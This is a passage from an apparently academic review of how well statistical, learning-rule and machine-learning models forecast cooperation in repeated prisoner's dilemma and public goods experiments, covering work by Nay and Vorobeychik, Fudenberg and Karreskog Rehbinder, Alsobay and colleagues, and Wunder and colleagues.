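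The rule consists of two logistic regressions. The first gives the probability of cooperating in round 1 from the design alone: *r*₁, *r*₂, δ, the probability of a reversed choice, three yes-or-no variables (random payoffs, random ending, continuous time), and the products of δ with each payoff number. The second covers all later rounds and adds both players' last moves, the round number and two more products to these inputs. With constants, the two regressions have 25 coefficients, which is few for 168,386 choices. But all ten coefficients of the first regression depend on only 29 different combinations of design values in each fit.

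For each held-out design, Nay and Vorobeychik first predicted every move from the real previous moves, and then simulated the game from its description. They compared their rule with four others:

- the first regression, used in every round;
- the second regression, used in every round, with coin tosses in place of the missing moves before round 1;
- self-tuning EWA (fEWA), the learning rule described in the previous section;
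- a constant, the average cooperation rate in the other designs.

| | Both regressions | First-move regression | Later-move regression | fEWA | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moves predicted correctly | 68% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| Later moves predicted correctly | 86% | 68% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| Correlation of simulated and real cooperation, round by round | 0.755 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.241 | −0.697 |
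| Correlation of simulated and real averages | 0.774 | 0.819 | 0.721 | 0.106 | −0.724 |
| Error, round by round | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.224 |
| Error on averages | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.194 | 0.203 |

The top two rows cover next-move prediction, and the rest cover whole-game simulation. The errors are root mean squared errors, so 0.126 means the simulated cooperation rate was typically off by about 13 percentage points.

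The 86% figure applies only to moves after the first. If each percentage held for all choices of its kind, the rule would predict about 83% of all moves correctly. Part of this accuracy comes from players' tendency to repeat their own moves. Nay and Vorobeychik found that a player's last move was the best single predictor of the next one. None of the four rivals always predicts that a player will repeat their last move, so it is unclear how much the other inputs add.

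In the simulations, the full rule reduces the squared error in forecasts of average cooperation by 61% relative to the constant, and the first-move regression reduces it by 69%. The regression uses no information about what happens during the game and forecasts the same cooperation rate for every round of a given design. It predicts later moves much worse than the full rule, 68% against 86%, but forecasts the averages slightly better, as the coin toss did in the toy case. The difference in the averages is not statistically significant, so the results show only that the full simulation did not beat the simpler model.

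Nay and Vorobeychik calculated the correlation of 0.755 over 212 round-by-round averages from all the designs together. Those averages differ mostly because the designs differ, so the correlation is a poor measure of how well the simulation tracks the rise or fall of cooperation during a game. The first-move regression reaches 0.709 even though it forecasts a flat line for each design. The full rule does slightly better, as one would expect if it captures some of the movement over time, but this difference is not significant either.

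A typical miss of 13 points is larger than many of the effects that experimenters look for. In one pair of designs in the data, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 increased cooperation from 31% to 36%. A simulator can still predict the difference between two designs correctly when it misses both cooperation rates in the same direction. Nay and Vorobeychik found that their held-out forecasts mostly agreed with the original papers about which changes raised cooperation. The exception was random payoffs in a game framed as losses, where real cooperation fell from 57% to 31% but simulated cooperation differed only slightly. Only two of the thirty designs had random payoffs, so when one was held out, the rule's training data included just one other example.

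### Why the first move matters so much

People in these games tend to repeat their last move. Suppose a player does so with probability 0.86. Someone who cooperated in round 1 is then 72 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 2 than someone who defected (86% against 14%). The gap shrinks by the same factor each round, to 52, 37 and 27 points in rounds 3, 4 and 5. The games in the data lasted five rounds on average, so the first move still mattered at the end of a typical one. At δ = 0.5, half of the supergames end after the first round, so the first move is the only one played in them.

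Nay and Vorobeychik tested this in their simulator by fixing the first moves. With all design variables at their average values, agents who defected in round 1 cooperated 18% of the time afterwards, and agents who cooperated in round 1 did so 68% of the time. The design could offset part of this difference: agents who defected first cooperated 43% of the time in the most favourable design, and agents who cooperated first did so 35% of the time in the least favourable one.

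These simulated numbers probably exaggerate the effect of dictating people's first moves in a real experiment. People who choose to cooperate in round 1 tend to be more cooperative in general. A rule fitted to everyone's pooled choices treats these lasting differences as an effect of the last move, so agents forced to cooperate at the start then behave like habitual cooperators.

Later work by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also suggests that the first move is important. Their model lets the design and past experience influence only the first round of each supergame, and it forecast held-out data at least as well as more complicated models.

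### Was fEWA a fair rival?

With an error of 0.194, fEWA is scarcely better than the constant, and its next-move accuracy is identical to the constant's. The main reason, which Nay and Vorobeychik give themselves, is that the fEWA formula includes payoffs but does not account for δ, random payoffs, reversed choices or continuous time. With the same payoffs, fEWA agents start games with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 in exactly the same way, whereas people start them differently. This is a serious weakness because the first move matters so much.

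Rules of this type are also poorly suited to the prisoner's dilemma. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, note that such models do poorly in repeated games where players can gain by cooperating instead of playing the equilibrium. One reason is that a rule that learns about single moves tends to learn to defect (see the previous section).

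A fairer test would use the first-move regression to set fEWA's starting attractions and apply learning only to the later rounds, or would let the agents learn about whole strategies, as Ioannou and Romero did. Nay and Vorobeychik tried neither. In their defence, fEWA was a leading model for forecasting play in new games, and a researcher who used it as published would have got roughly this result. The comparison therefore shows that a learning rule without information about the design forecasts poorly, but not that regressions are better than learning rules in general.

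Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, trained a small neural network on 8,257 sequences of nine moves from the same data. They report a mean squared error of 0.12 for the network and 0.75 for Nay and Vorobeychik's regression. But tossing a coin for every move would give an error of only about 0.5, so the 0.75 is hard to reconcile with a regression that predicts 86% of later moves correctly, and there may be a mistake in the comparison. The test was also easier, because Lin and colleagues supplied the real first move and split the sequences at random, so the network could be trained and tested on the same designs.

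### How a constant gets a negative correlation

It may seem odd that a constant forecast has a correlation of −0.7 with the real results, when a true constant has no correlation with anything. The reason is that the constant changes slightly each time. To forecast a design, Nay and Vorobeychik averaged the others, and leaving out a cooperative design lowers the average of the rest. If *N* designs have the mean μ, the mean without design *j* is

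(*N*μ − *y*(*j*))/(*N* − 1),

where *y*(*j*) is cooperation in design *j*. The higher *y*(*j*), the lower the forecast. The average of the thirty designs is about 41%. Without the most cooperative design (78%) it is 39.6%, and without the least cooperative (10%) it is 41.9%.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this correlation is exactly −1 when every case has equal weight. The correlation here is weaker, presumably because Nay and Vorobeychik averaged over choices, which gives large designs more weight. The artefact also lowers the score of any model whose forecasts stay close to the average, which probably includes fEWA. It has little effect on the errors in the bottom rows of the table, so they are safer to compare.

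### Simulating designs outside the data

After these tests, Nay and Vorobeychik refitted the rule to all thirty designs and used it, as they had intended, to measure how strongly each variable affected cooperation. They simulated thousands of artificial designs, spread evenly over the possible values of each variable. Both δ and *r*₂ had very large positive effects. A random ending and *r*₁ had moderate positive effects, and reversed choices and random payoffs had negative ones. They concluded that an institution promotes cooperation more by widening the payoff gap between mutual cooperation and being the only cooperator than by widening the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

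Many of the artificial designs lie far from any that people have played:

| | Values in the experiments | Values in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Probability of a reversed choice | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.5 |
| *r*₁ | 0.11 to 0.61 | 0 to 1 |
| *r*₂ | 0.53 to 0.95 | 0 to 1 |

The range for δ is barely wider than in the data, so the conclusion about δ is fairly safe. But if the draws were independent, only about 8% of the artificial designs fall within the tested range on all four variables. At the upper limit for reversed choices, a player's decision has no influence on what happens, and no participant in the data faced anything like that. The simulations also mixed random payoffs and reversed choices freely with both kinds of ending, while the experiments included random payoffs only in games of fixed length and reversed choices only in games with a random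 ending. About a quarter of the artificial games are not prisoner's dilemmas by Nay and Vorobeychik's own definition, because they violate the condition 2R > T + S, which is the same as *r*₂ > 0.5.

The surprising result about *r*₂ most needs a check, and their data allow a rough one. In Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, *r*₁ was always 0.33 while *r*₂ was either 0.61 or 0.72. Raising *r*₂ increased cooperation by 1, 1, 1 and 8 percentage points in the four available comparisons. In an experiment by Friedman and Oprea, *r*₁ rose from 0.14 to 0.43 while *r*₂ stayed at 0.71, and cooperation rose from 33% to 62%. A second pair of treatments, with *r*₂ at 0.56, shows a similar increase. So where experimenters changed one number and held the other fixed, *r*₁ seems to matter more, as one would expect from Delta-RD. This evidence comes from only a few designs in two experiments, and Friedman and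 Oprea's games were played in near-continuous time. In most of the other experiments that varied the payoffs, *r*₁ and *r*₂ rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate with any regression.

### People against fitted algorithms

Letting a person play against a fitted agent is a test between supplying the whole history and supplying none of it. Shachat and Swarthout propose this test as a standard, by which a model of human play is the true one if a person's games against it look just like games between two people.

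They used two two-player games with two actions per player. Pursue-Evade is a zero-sum game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. In Gamble-Safe, each player chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or nothing, depending on the opponent's choice. They fitted a reinforcement rule and EWA to the choices of pairs of people who had played 100 or 200 rounds. They could not estimate EWA for Gamble-Safe because two pairs had settled into a pattern that had almost zero probability under the model.

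Then 84 new participants played each other in pairs for 23 rounds while the computer updated the algorithm's scores from their moves. After that, Shachat and Swarthout replaced each person's opponent with an algorithm without telling the participants.

When a person chose one action too often, the algorithm usually shifted towards the best reply, and the two frequencies were strongly correlated in four of the six combinations of game, algorithm and role. But these shifts were too weak for the algorithm to earn significantly more than a person in the same position in any of the six, and in two it earned significantly less. One participant took the safe payoff in every round, so the algorithm could have earned 2 each time by gambling, yet it gambled only about 70% of the time. Shachat and Swarthout describe earlier experiments in which people did better against a simpler opponent, a computer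 playing a fixed mixture of moves. Participants noticed when the mixture was far from optimal and changed their own play enough to profit from it.

Neither of the usual tests had revealed this weakness. When the fitted algorithms played each other, they reproduced the average frequencies of human pairs, though with less variation between pairs. Both players in such a simulation adapt slowly, so neither gives the other much to exploit. Simulations with these agents would therefore tend to understate how quickly one player takes advantage of another.

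How far this carries over to the prisoner's dilemma is uncertain, because neither of those games offers the same kind of gain from sustained cooperation. *Facing the Grim Truth* studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with computer opponents that followed a fixed rule instead of learning. People cooperated too much when δ was low and too little when it was high, so they too respond to some incentives more weakly than they should. Some never cooperated, and others always did.

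## What counts as a new design

Nay and Vorobeychik withheld each of their thirty designs in turn, but some withheld designs are more familiar than others. The remaining data may include the same payoffs with a slightly different continuation probability or, as with random payoffs, only one similar example. A forecast's difficulty depends on what has changed since researchers collected the data. The table below lists possible changes, roughly from small to large.

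| What is new | Example | A test against human data |
|---|---|---|
| Only the people | Another session of a design in the data | Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder forecast withheld sessions |
| Parameter values inside the tested range | δ = 0.8, when the data include 0.75 and 0.875 | Alsobay and colleagues forecast 20 new public goods settings |
| Parameter values outside the tested range | Payoffs that favour cooperation more than any in the data | Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder withheld whole ranges of Delta-RD |
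| The length | Twice as many supergames | Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder forecast the second halves of sessions from first halves |
| A rule | Payoffs become partly random | Nay and Vorobeychik missed the effect |
| The game | A public goods game instead of a prisoner's dilemma | Kolumbus and Noti predicted moves in an unseen game, but from its real history |

The order is not strict, since doubling the length of a familiar game may matter more than using payoffs slightly outside the tested range. A design can also lie within the tested range on every variable and still combine the values in a way nobody has tried.

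Most reported successes belong in the upper rows. Nay and Gilligan's machine predicted 82% of the withheld choices, but those choices came from the same five papers as the training data. Lin and colleagues also tested their network on designs that were already in its training data. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes such out-of-sample tests from out-of-domain tests. In an out-of-sample test, the training and test data come from the same distribution and differ only by chance. In an out-of-domain test the distributions differ, as they do when an economist forecasts demand for one set of insurance plans from data on another. Good out-of-sample results are weak evidence that a model will predict well out of domain.

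### Six parameters for 161 sessions

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used a single model for three of the tests in the table. They combined 103 sessions from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey with 58 sessions from later papers. The 161 sessions contain 232,298 choices by 2,612 participants and cover 28 designs when payoffs are put on a common scale. In every session, supergames ended at random and players saw each other's moves without error.

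They noticed that the design strongly affects how people open a supergame but hardly affects how they continue. In the online appendix they split the data at a Delta-RD of about 0.13. People cooperated in 70% of first rounds above the split and 32% below it. After mutual cooperation, they cooperated 97% of the time above the split and 95% below it, and after mutual defection, 7% and 4%. When only one player had cooperated, the rate in the next round was about 30% in both groups. The outcome of the first round alone explains 58.2% of the variance in how much a participant cooperates in the rest of the supergame. Adding the payoffs, δ and Delta-RD raises this only to 58.6%.

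Their model therefore lets the design and past experience influence only the first round. The probability that a player cooperates in the first round of supergame *s* is

P(cooperate) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + β × Delta-RD + *e*(*s*)))),

where *e*(*s*) is the player's experience. It starts at 0, and after each supergame it changes according to

*e*(*s*) = *e*(*s*−1) + λ × *a*(*s*−1) × *V*(*s*−1).

Here *a* is 1 if the player opened the previous supergame by cooperating and −1 if by defecting, and *V* is the total rescaled payoff from that supergame. λ is the speed of learning in this model, unlike in EWA, where it was the random component. From the second round on, every player in every design follows the same memory-one rule, with one probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation, one after a mismatch and one after mutual defection. The model's six parameters are these three probabilities,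 α, β and λ.

The estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182, with cooperation probabilities of 0.995, 0.355 and 0.012. In the game from the first section, with *g* = *l* = 2 and δ = 0.8, Delta-RD is 0, and the model predicts that 43% of people will cooperate in their very first round. Suppose the first supergame lasts five rounds, the average at this δ.

- If both players cooperate throughout, each earns 5 and will open the next supergame by cooperating with probability 66%.
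- If one defects at first and both defect afterwards, the defector earns 3, and the probability falls to 31%. The partner loses 2 and falls to 35%.
- If both defect throughout, each earns 0 and learns nothing.

The last case is an odd consequence of giving mutual defection a payoff of zero. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried a version that estimated the neutral payoff from the data, but its forecasts were no better.

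### The memory-one rule by hand

Suppose that half of all players cooperate in the first round. With random pairing, both players cooperate in 25% of pairs, one does in 50%, and neither does in 25%. The cooperation rate in round 2 is then

0.25 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.355 + 0.25 × 0.012 = 0.43.

Round 3 depends on the new mix of pairs. Both players cooperate in round 2 with probability 0.995² after mutual cooperation, 0.355² after a mismatch and 0.012² after mutual defection. Weighting these by the shares of pairs gives 31% of pairs in mutual cooperation. The same calculation gives 24% in a mismatch and 45% in mutual defection, so cooperation in round 3 is

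0.31 × 0.995 + 0.24 × 0.355 + 0.45 × 0.012 = 0.40.

After that it falls more slowly, to 38% in round 5, because few mismatched pairs remain. In each round, a mismatched pair moves to mutual cooperation with probability 0.13, moves to mutual defection with probability 0.42, and otherwise stays mismatched. So about 23% of mismatched pairs end up cooperating and the rest defecting.

If one ignores the rare later slips, cooperation settles at about 19% when 30% of players open by cooperating, 37% when half do, and 59% when 70% do. A forecaster who predicts the openings correctly will therefore be nearly right about the rest of the supergame, even with a crude rule for the later rounds.

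### Fitting to simulated paths

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder chose their parameters by matching the agents' simulated cooperation rates to people's in every round of every supergame, rather than by likelihood. The agents never received a real move or a real payoff. Simulated paths also depend on chance, so each search used the same random numbers for every candidate set of values. Differences between candidates therefore came only from the parameters.

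They checked the procedure on artificial data from known rules, to see whether it could distinguish their model from one in which agents learn which fixed strategy to play. The right model had the lower error in at least 99% of their resamples. Salmon's four methods had done much worse at identifying learning rules, but this test compared only two quite different models.

The simulations did use one fact about the real sessions, which was how many supergames people played and how many rounds each lasted. These lengths are drawn at random and affect cooperation, so a researcher forecasting a future session would have to fix them in advance or average over many possible sequences.

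### How the errors grew

In their main test, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the sessions into ten groups, fitted the model to nine of them and forecast average cooperation in each session of the tenth. Each design had almost six sessions on average, so the training data usually contained other sessions of the design being forecast, which differed only in their participants and supergame lengths.

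For a harder test, they sorted the designs into five ranges: designs in which no equilibrium supports cooperation, designs in which one does but cooperating is not risk-dominant, and three ranges of positive Delta-RD. They fitted the model to four ranges and forecast the fifth. They also fitted it to the first halves of some sessions and forecast the second halves of other sessions.

The table gives mean squared errors for average cooperation. The benchmarks are a constant, a simple regression on Delta-RD, and the best of several machine-learning methods. The machine-learning methods forecast a session's cooperation directly from its features, including the payoffs, δ and the number of supergames.

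| What the forecast covers | Constant | Regression on Delta-RD | Best machine-learning method | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 0.0517 | 0.0189 | 0.0143 | 0.0138 |
| An unseen range of Delta-RD | 0.0885 | 0.0255 | 0.0235 | 0.0177 |
| Second halves of sessions | 0.0695 | 0.0281 | 0.0254 | 0.0220 |

The learning model's predictions were typically off by 12, 13 and 15 percentage points in the three tests, and the best machine-learning method's by 12, 15 and 16.

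For new sessions, the difference between the two is far too small to be significant. Liang counts this among the problems where an economic model comes close to the best achievable accuracy, using flexible algorithms to estimate that best. The estimate may be poor because the algorithms had only 161 sessions to learn from, and Liang adds that more data could change the comparison.

The learning model's lead is larger for an unseen range. It is significant against every machine-learning method except the best one, support vector regression, where it falls just short of significance. For second halves, the lead is significant against all of them except boosted trees. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder say in their introduction that it is significant against boosted trees too, but the 95% interval from their paired comparison just includes zero.

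A different machine-learning method did best in each test. Comparing against the best one each time favours machine learning, since a researcher would have to choose a method before seeing the results. Lasso, a regression that drops weak inputs, was the best of these methods on new sessions, but its error on an unseen range was 0.0267. Boosted trees did almost as well on new sessions, with an error of 0.0147, but their error on an unseen range was 0.0454.

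The test is easier than it sounds, for two reasons. Only the two extreme ranges required extrapolation, because the training data included designs on both sides of the other three. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also studied all the sessions before deciding that learning should affect only the first round, so they withheld each range's data when estimating the parameters but not when choosing the form of the model.

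### Why structure helped more further away

Boosted trees illustrate how a model without structure can fail on new designs. Each tree sorts the training sessions into groups by yes-or-no questions about their features and forecasts one number for each group. If the training data lack the designs that favour cooperation most, a tree will group such a design with the most cooperative sessions in the data and give it the same forecast, however much more favourable the new design is.

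The simulated agents respond to a new design through what they earn in it. If the temptation to defect is smaller, or supergames last longer, agents who open by cooperating earn more relative to those who defect, and they cooperate more often later. The speed of learning and the memory-one rule stay the same. Only the direct effect of Delta-RD on the first round has to be extrapolated beyond the data, and it is weak: raising Delta-RD from 0 to 0.3 increases cooperation in the first round of a session from 43% to only 53%. By the last supergame of a session, about 88% of the differences in opening play between designs come from experience, according to the fitted model. Learning from payoffs also helps predict longer sessions, because the simulation can run for more supergames, while a regression requires an assumption about how a trend continues.

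Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern for a different kind of decision in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They gathered data from 44 groups of participants, who had stated the sure amount they valued as much as a gamble with two prizes. They compared two standard economic models of risky choice with two machine-learning methods.

The machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate than the economic models in 38 of the 44 cases when trained and tested on the same group. Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could reach on the second group. Cumulative prospect theory, the better of the two economic models, did well for most pairs of groups, with the middle 90% of its ratios between 1.02 and 2.62. The same range for a random forest, which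 averages many decision trees, was 1.02 to 6.42.

When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. The machine-learning methods therefore lost accuracy when the gambles changed, not when only the people did. The study covered individual decisions, so it is indirect evidence about games. Liang, a co-author, finds it plausible that economic models extrapolate better but says this needs more evidence.

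Assumptions built into the agents help only if they hold in the new design. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used only data from games in which players see each other's moves without error, because too few experiments exist on games with such errors. When the computer sometimes changes a player's move, people seem to base their choices on more past rounds. Agents that look back only one round could then make confident but wrong predictions, and fitting them to more of the old data would not reveal the problem.

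Some forecasts are untested even for games with the existing structure. Designs with equal δ and equal *g* + *l* have the same Delta-RD, so a regression on Delta-RD predicts the same cooperation rate for them. In the simulations, though, a larger *g* relative to *l* lowers cooperation when Delta-RD is high and raises it when Delta-RD is low. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder note that there are not enough experiments to test this directly. Comparing two such designs with different values of *g* would be a good experiment, since the two methods predict different results.

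Randomly withholding past experiments may never turn up a game that a model predicts poorly, because experimenters tend to choose similar games. Liang describes work with Drew Fudenberg on games that people play only once. The Level-1 model, in which a player chooses the best reply to an opponent who picks at random, predicted choices in the existing laboratory games very well. They trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model would fail, generated new games of that type and had people play them. The model predicted choices in those games poorly, although people's choices followed a consistent pattern.

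### One design, several outcomes

Part of the remaining error comes from differences between sessions of the same design. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report that the variance between such sessions was 0.0145 in the first halves and 0.0196 in the second halves. A forecast that gives every session of a design the same number could hardly have an error below 0.0196 for the second halves. Their model's error was 0.0220, so most of it may be variation that no forecast based on the design could remove.

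They simulated the six designs of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment for 10,000 supergames to see how large this variation might become, with 1,000 sessions of 14 players per design. The table gives the median and the middle 90% of sessions.

| R | δ | Delta-RD | Cooperation, 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | −0.32 | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| 40 | 0.5 | −0.11 | 0% | 1% | 5% |
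| 32 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0% | 6% | 38% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0% | 40% | 79% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 18% | 51% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 54% | 80% | 100% |

With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, a session can end almost anywhere between no cooperation and 79%, even though every agent has the same decision rule. This is because early luck has lasting effects. An agent cooperates in its first round with probability 47%. If it meets a cooperator and the supergame lasts one round, the probability rises to 51%. If the two cooperate for six rounds, it rises to 72%. Since δ is 0.5, only one supergame in 32 lasts that long, but when an early one does, the probability rises for agents in every cooperating pair at once. Those agents then cooperate more with their next partners, who therefore earn more from cooperating. A run of short supergames or a few early defectors can start the opposite process.

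Larger sessions reduce this effect but don't remove it. With 100 players the range is 15% to 64%, and with 1,000 players it is still 24% to 60%. It shrinks to 44% to 49% only when a session has 1,000 players and every simulated supergame has the expected number of rounds. Much of the chance variation therefore comes from the random supergame lengths, which all pairs in a session share, so recruiting more people does not average it out.

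Nobody can check the figures for 10,000 supergames against human play, since people cannot play nearly that many in one sitting, but Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder could compare the spread of cooperation in real and simulated sessions of normal length. In designs with a Delta-RD between 0 and 0.15, average cooperation ranged from 15% to 70% in the middle 90% of real sessions and from 21% to 65% in the middle 90% of simulated ones. Human and simulated sessions both varied least where Delta-RD is negative and most in this intermediate range. This agreement is encouraging because they had fitted the model only to average paths. But the simulated range was narrower than the real one in all five groups of designs. Each group also contains several designs, so some of the agreement comes from differences between designs rather than between sessions of one design.

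A good simulation should therefore forecast a range as well as an average. If it gives a 90% range for a design, about nine in ten new sessions should fall inside it. A correct forecast of the average can look wrong when an experimenter runs only a few sessions. With the variance of 0.0196 above, a session typically differs from its design's average by 14 percentage points, and the average of three sessions typically differs from it by about 8. For the same reason, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder advise caution about human experiments that test designs of intermediate Delta-RD with only a few sessions.

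### Fourteen features at once

Alsobay and colleagues fitted statistical models to forecast unseen designs. The models predict the result of a public goods game directly from its features, without agents or decision rules. The 14 features included group size (2 to 20 players), length (1 to 30 rounds), the marginal per capita return (0.06 to 0.7) and whether players' money started in the common pool or in their own accounts.

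They spread the first wave of designs as evenly as possible over these ranges and got 150 usable pairs of games, one with punishment and one without. For a second wave they drew 20 new settings at random from the same ranges and ran each 8 to 12 times in both versions. The models had to forecast the average efficiency with punishment in these 20 settings. Efficiency is a group's net earnings as a percentage of what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything and nobody had punished or rewarded.

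| Forecast | Typical error, in points of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.52 |
| Ordinary regression | 5.22 |
| Random forest | 5.40 |
| Neural network | 5.80 |
| Boosted trees | 6.33 |
| Average forecast of 500 laypeople | 6.44 |
| Average forecast of 53 academics | 6.53 |
| Average efficiency with punishment in the first wave | 6.61 |
| Assumption that punishment changes nothing | 7.13 |

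The elastic net is a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero, and this one also included the product of every pair of features. It reduced the squared error by 53% relative to the first-wave average. None of the 553 human forecasters did better, and as a group the academics did no better than the laypeople.

The result is impressive but belongs in the upper part of the ladder. All 20 settings were new combinations of features, but each feature lay within the tested range, and participants came from the same kind of online panel. The models also received the efficiency that groups had reached in the same setting without punishment, so a researcher has to run half of the new experiment before using them. This is reasonable for someone observing a group and deciding whether to introduce punishment, but it makes the task much easier than forecasting from a description alone,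 as Nay and Vorobeychik did, as well as Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder.

The elastic net's lead over the other models is also less certain than it appears in the table. In cross-validation on the first wave, the neural network had the lowest error, 12.5 points against 12.9 for the elastic net. Choosing it on that basis would have reduced the squared error in the new settings by only about 23%. When Alsobay and colleagues repeated the procedure on a newer version of the operating system, it selected a different neural network, whose error was 5.07 instead of 5.80. With only 20 test settings, differences of this size are not a good reason to prefer one model over another.

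Every model had an error of 12 to 14 points in the first wave and 4 to 7 in the second. The main reason is probably that the first wave had only one group for each version of a design, while results in the second were averaged over about ten groups. As with sessions of the prisoner's dilemma, a single group can end up far from the typical result for its design. Judging the models by single groups would make them look much worse than they are.

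The experiment also shows why it is risky to extrapolate one feature at a time. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. Starting with the money in the common pool helped when players could contribute any amount, but hurt when they had to give all or nothing. Chat was the most useful feature for the forecasts. Randomly shuffling it among the 20 settings raised the elastic net's error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most useful feature. The models could use these interactions because both versions of every rule occurred in the first wave. They could not forecast the effect of a rule that nobody had included, and the effect of a change of setting is even harder to forecast. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Science*, co-author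 Abdullah Almaatouq warns of a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run a similar set of experiments in the setting that interests them.

One group in the first wave shows what a new combination of rules can produce. Its 15 players could chat and reward each other, and a reward could be worth more to the receiver than it cost the giver. In the chat, they agreed to spend all their coins on rewarding one another every round. On a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything, the group scored 27, at least about ten times the score of any other group. Alsobay and colleagues excluded it as an outlier. Agents fitted only to contributions could not have found this plan, because they cannot send messages or give rewards.

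## Differences between players, and the full spread of behaviour

In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's simulations, every agent follows the same six-parameter rule. But in the same round of a public goods game, some real participants give everything and others nothing. They may come to the laboratory with different decision rules, which economists call heterogeneity, or they may follow the same rule but have had different partners and luck.

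A simulation produces the second kind of difference by itself, because each agent has its own history, but a researcher has to build in the first kind.

### One rule for everyone, or one for each player

Wunder and colleagues compared the two approaches on the networked public goods games that Suri and Watts had run online. Each game had 24 positions and ten rounds. Each player received 10 points per round and shared contributions with five neighbours instead of the whole group. People filled every position in 23 games. In 50 others, the computer played four positions and always contributed either everything or nothing.

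Their basic rule, the two-factor rule, forecasts a player's next contribution as

β₁ × (own last contribution) + β₂ × (neighbours' average last contribution).

A discounted version multiplies the second term by (1 − γ^*k*)/(1 − γ), where *k* is the number of rounds left, including the present one. This version assumes that giving now keeps the neighbours generous later, which is worth less as the end approaches. The parameter γ (gamma) combines a player's impatience with the rate at which they expect the neighbours' giving to shrink. If γ is 0.5, the multiplier is almost 2 in round 2, 1.5 in round 9 and 1 in round 10. A threshold version replaces the neighbours' average with a curve that rises steeply once that average passes a certain level.

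Wunder and colleagues first estimated one set of parameters for all players, leaving out one game at a time and forecasting each contribution in that game from the actual previous round. Then they estimated separate parameters for each player from most of that player's games and forecast the contributions in the rest. The table gives the typical error in points.

| Rule | Parameters | One rule for all | One rule per player |
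|---|---|---|---|
| Own last contribution only | 1 | 2.25 | 1.91 |
| Neighbours' average only | 1 | 3.16 | 2.20 |
| Two-factor | 2 | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| Discounted two-factor | 3 | 2.18 | 1.82 |
| Threshold | 4 | 2.16 | 1.80 |

Fitting separate parameters for each player reduces the two-factor rule's squared error by about 30%, even though each fit uses far less data. The two columns cover slightly different people, because Wunder and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than three games from the second. The gain also depends on having data from the same person's earlier play.

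The fitted parameters varied widely between players. Wunder and colleagues divided β₁ and γ into low, medium and high values and β₂ into low and high, which gives 18 possible types. Nine types each contained between 7% and 14% of the players and together covered almost 90%. The neighbours' contributions had a weight of at least 0.5 for 46% of players. Janssen and Ahn, who earlier fitted EWA to individual players in other public goods experiments, also needed about half of their possible types (8 of 16) to cover most people.

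### A good average and the wrong distribution

Wunder and colleagues plotted the average contributions from simulated and real games, and the curves were hard to tell apart, both with and without computer players. But hardly anyone in these games contributes the average. Most people give either 0 or 10, and over the rounds players move from 10 to 0, often in a single jump.

Agents that follow the two-factor rule change their contributions gradually instead. If β₁ is 0.6 and β₂ is 0.3, an agent that gave 10 and whose neighbours keep giving 5 on average will next contribute 7.5, 6, 5.1 and 4.6. A group of such agents soon gathers in the middle of the scale, where few human players are.

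Wunder and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the real share of players divided by the simulated share for each possible contribution, then averaging these logarithms, weighting each by the real share. Identical distributions score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means that the simulation gives the contributions people made, on average, about a third of the probability it should. The score is highest when a simulation almost never produces something people often do.

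A rule was fitted for each player using half of the games in each treatment. The rules were then put into simulated groups of 24, and rounds 2 to 10 were compared with the other half of the games. The discounted two-factor rule, which had forecast the average well, scored 1.83, meaning that it gave real contributions roughly a sixth of the right probability.

### Turning each rule into a random one

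Their remedy was to reinterpret the forecast. If a player gave 10 last time and the rule forecasts 7.5, they treat 7.5 as an average over two very different actions: giving 10 again with probability 0.75 and giving nothing otherwise. In general, the probability of repeating the last contribution is the forecast divided by that contribution, or

φ = β₁ + β₂ × (neighbours' average)/(own last contribution).

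Some players do choose intermediate amounts, so the agent also picks a random whole number from 1 to 10 with a small probability ε (epsilon), which Wunder and colleagues estimated from the data. These random amounts average 5.5, so the agent's probability of repeating is lowered to keep the overall average unchanged. If ε is 0.1, the agent in the example gives 10 again with probability 0.695, a random amount with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.205, which still averages 7.5. An agent that gave nothing last time gives nothing again, apart from an occasional random contribution.

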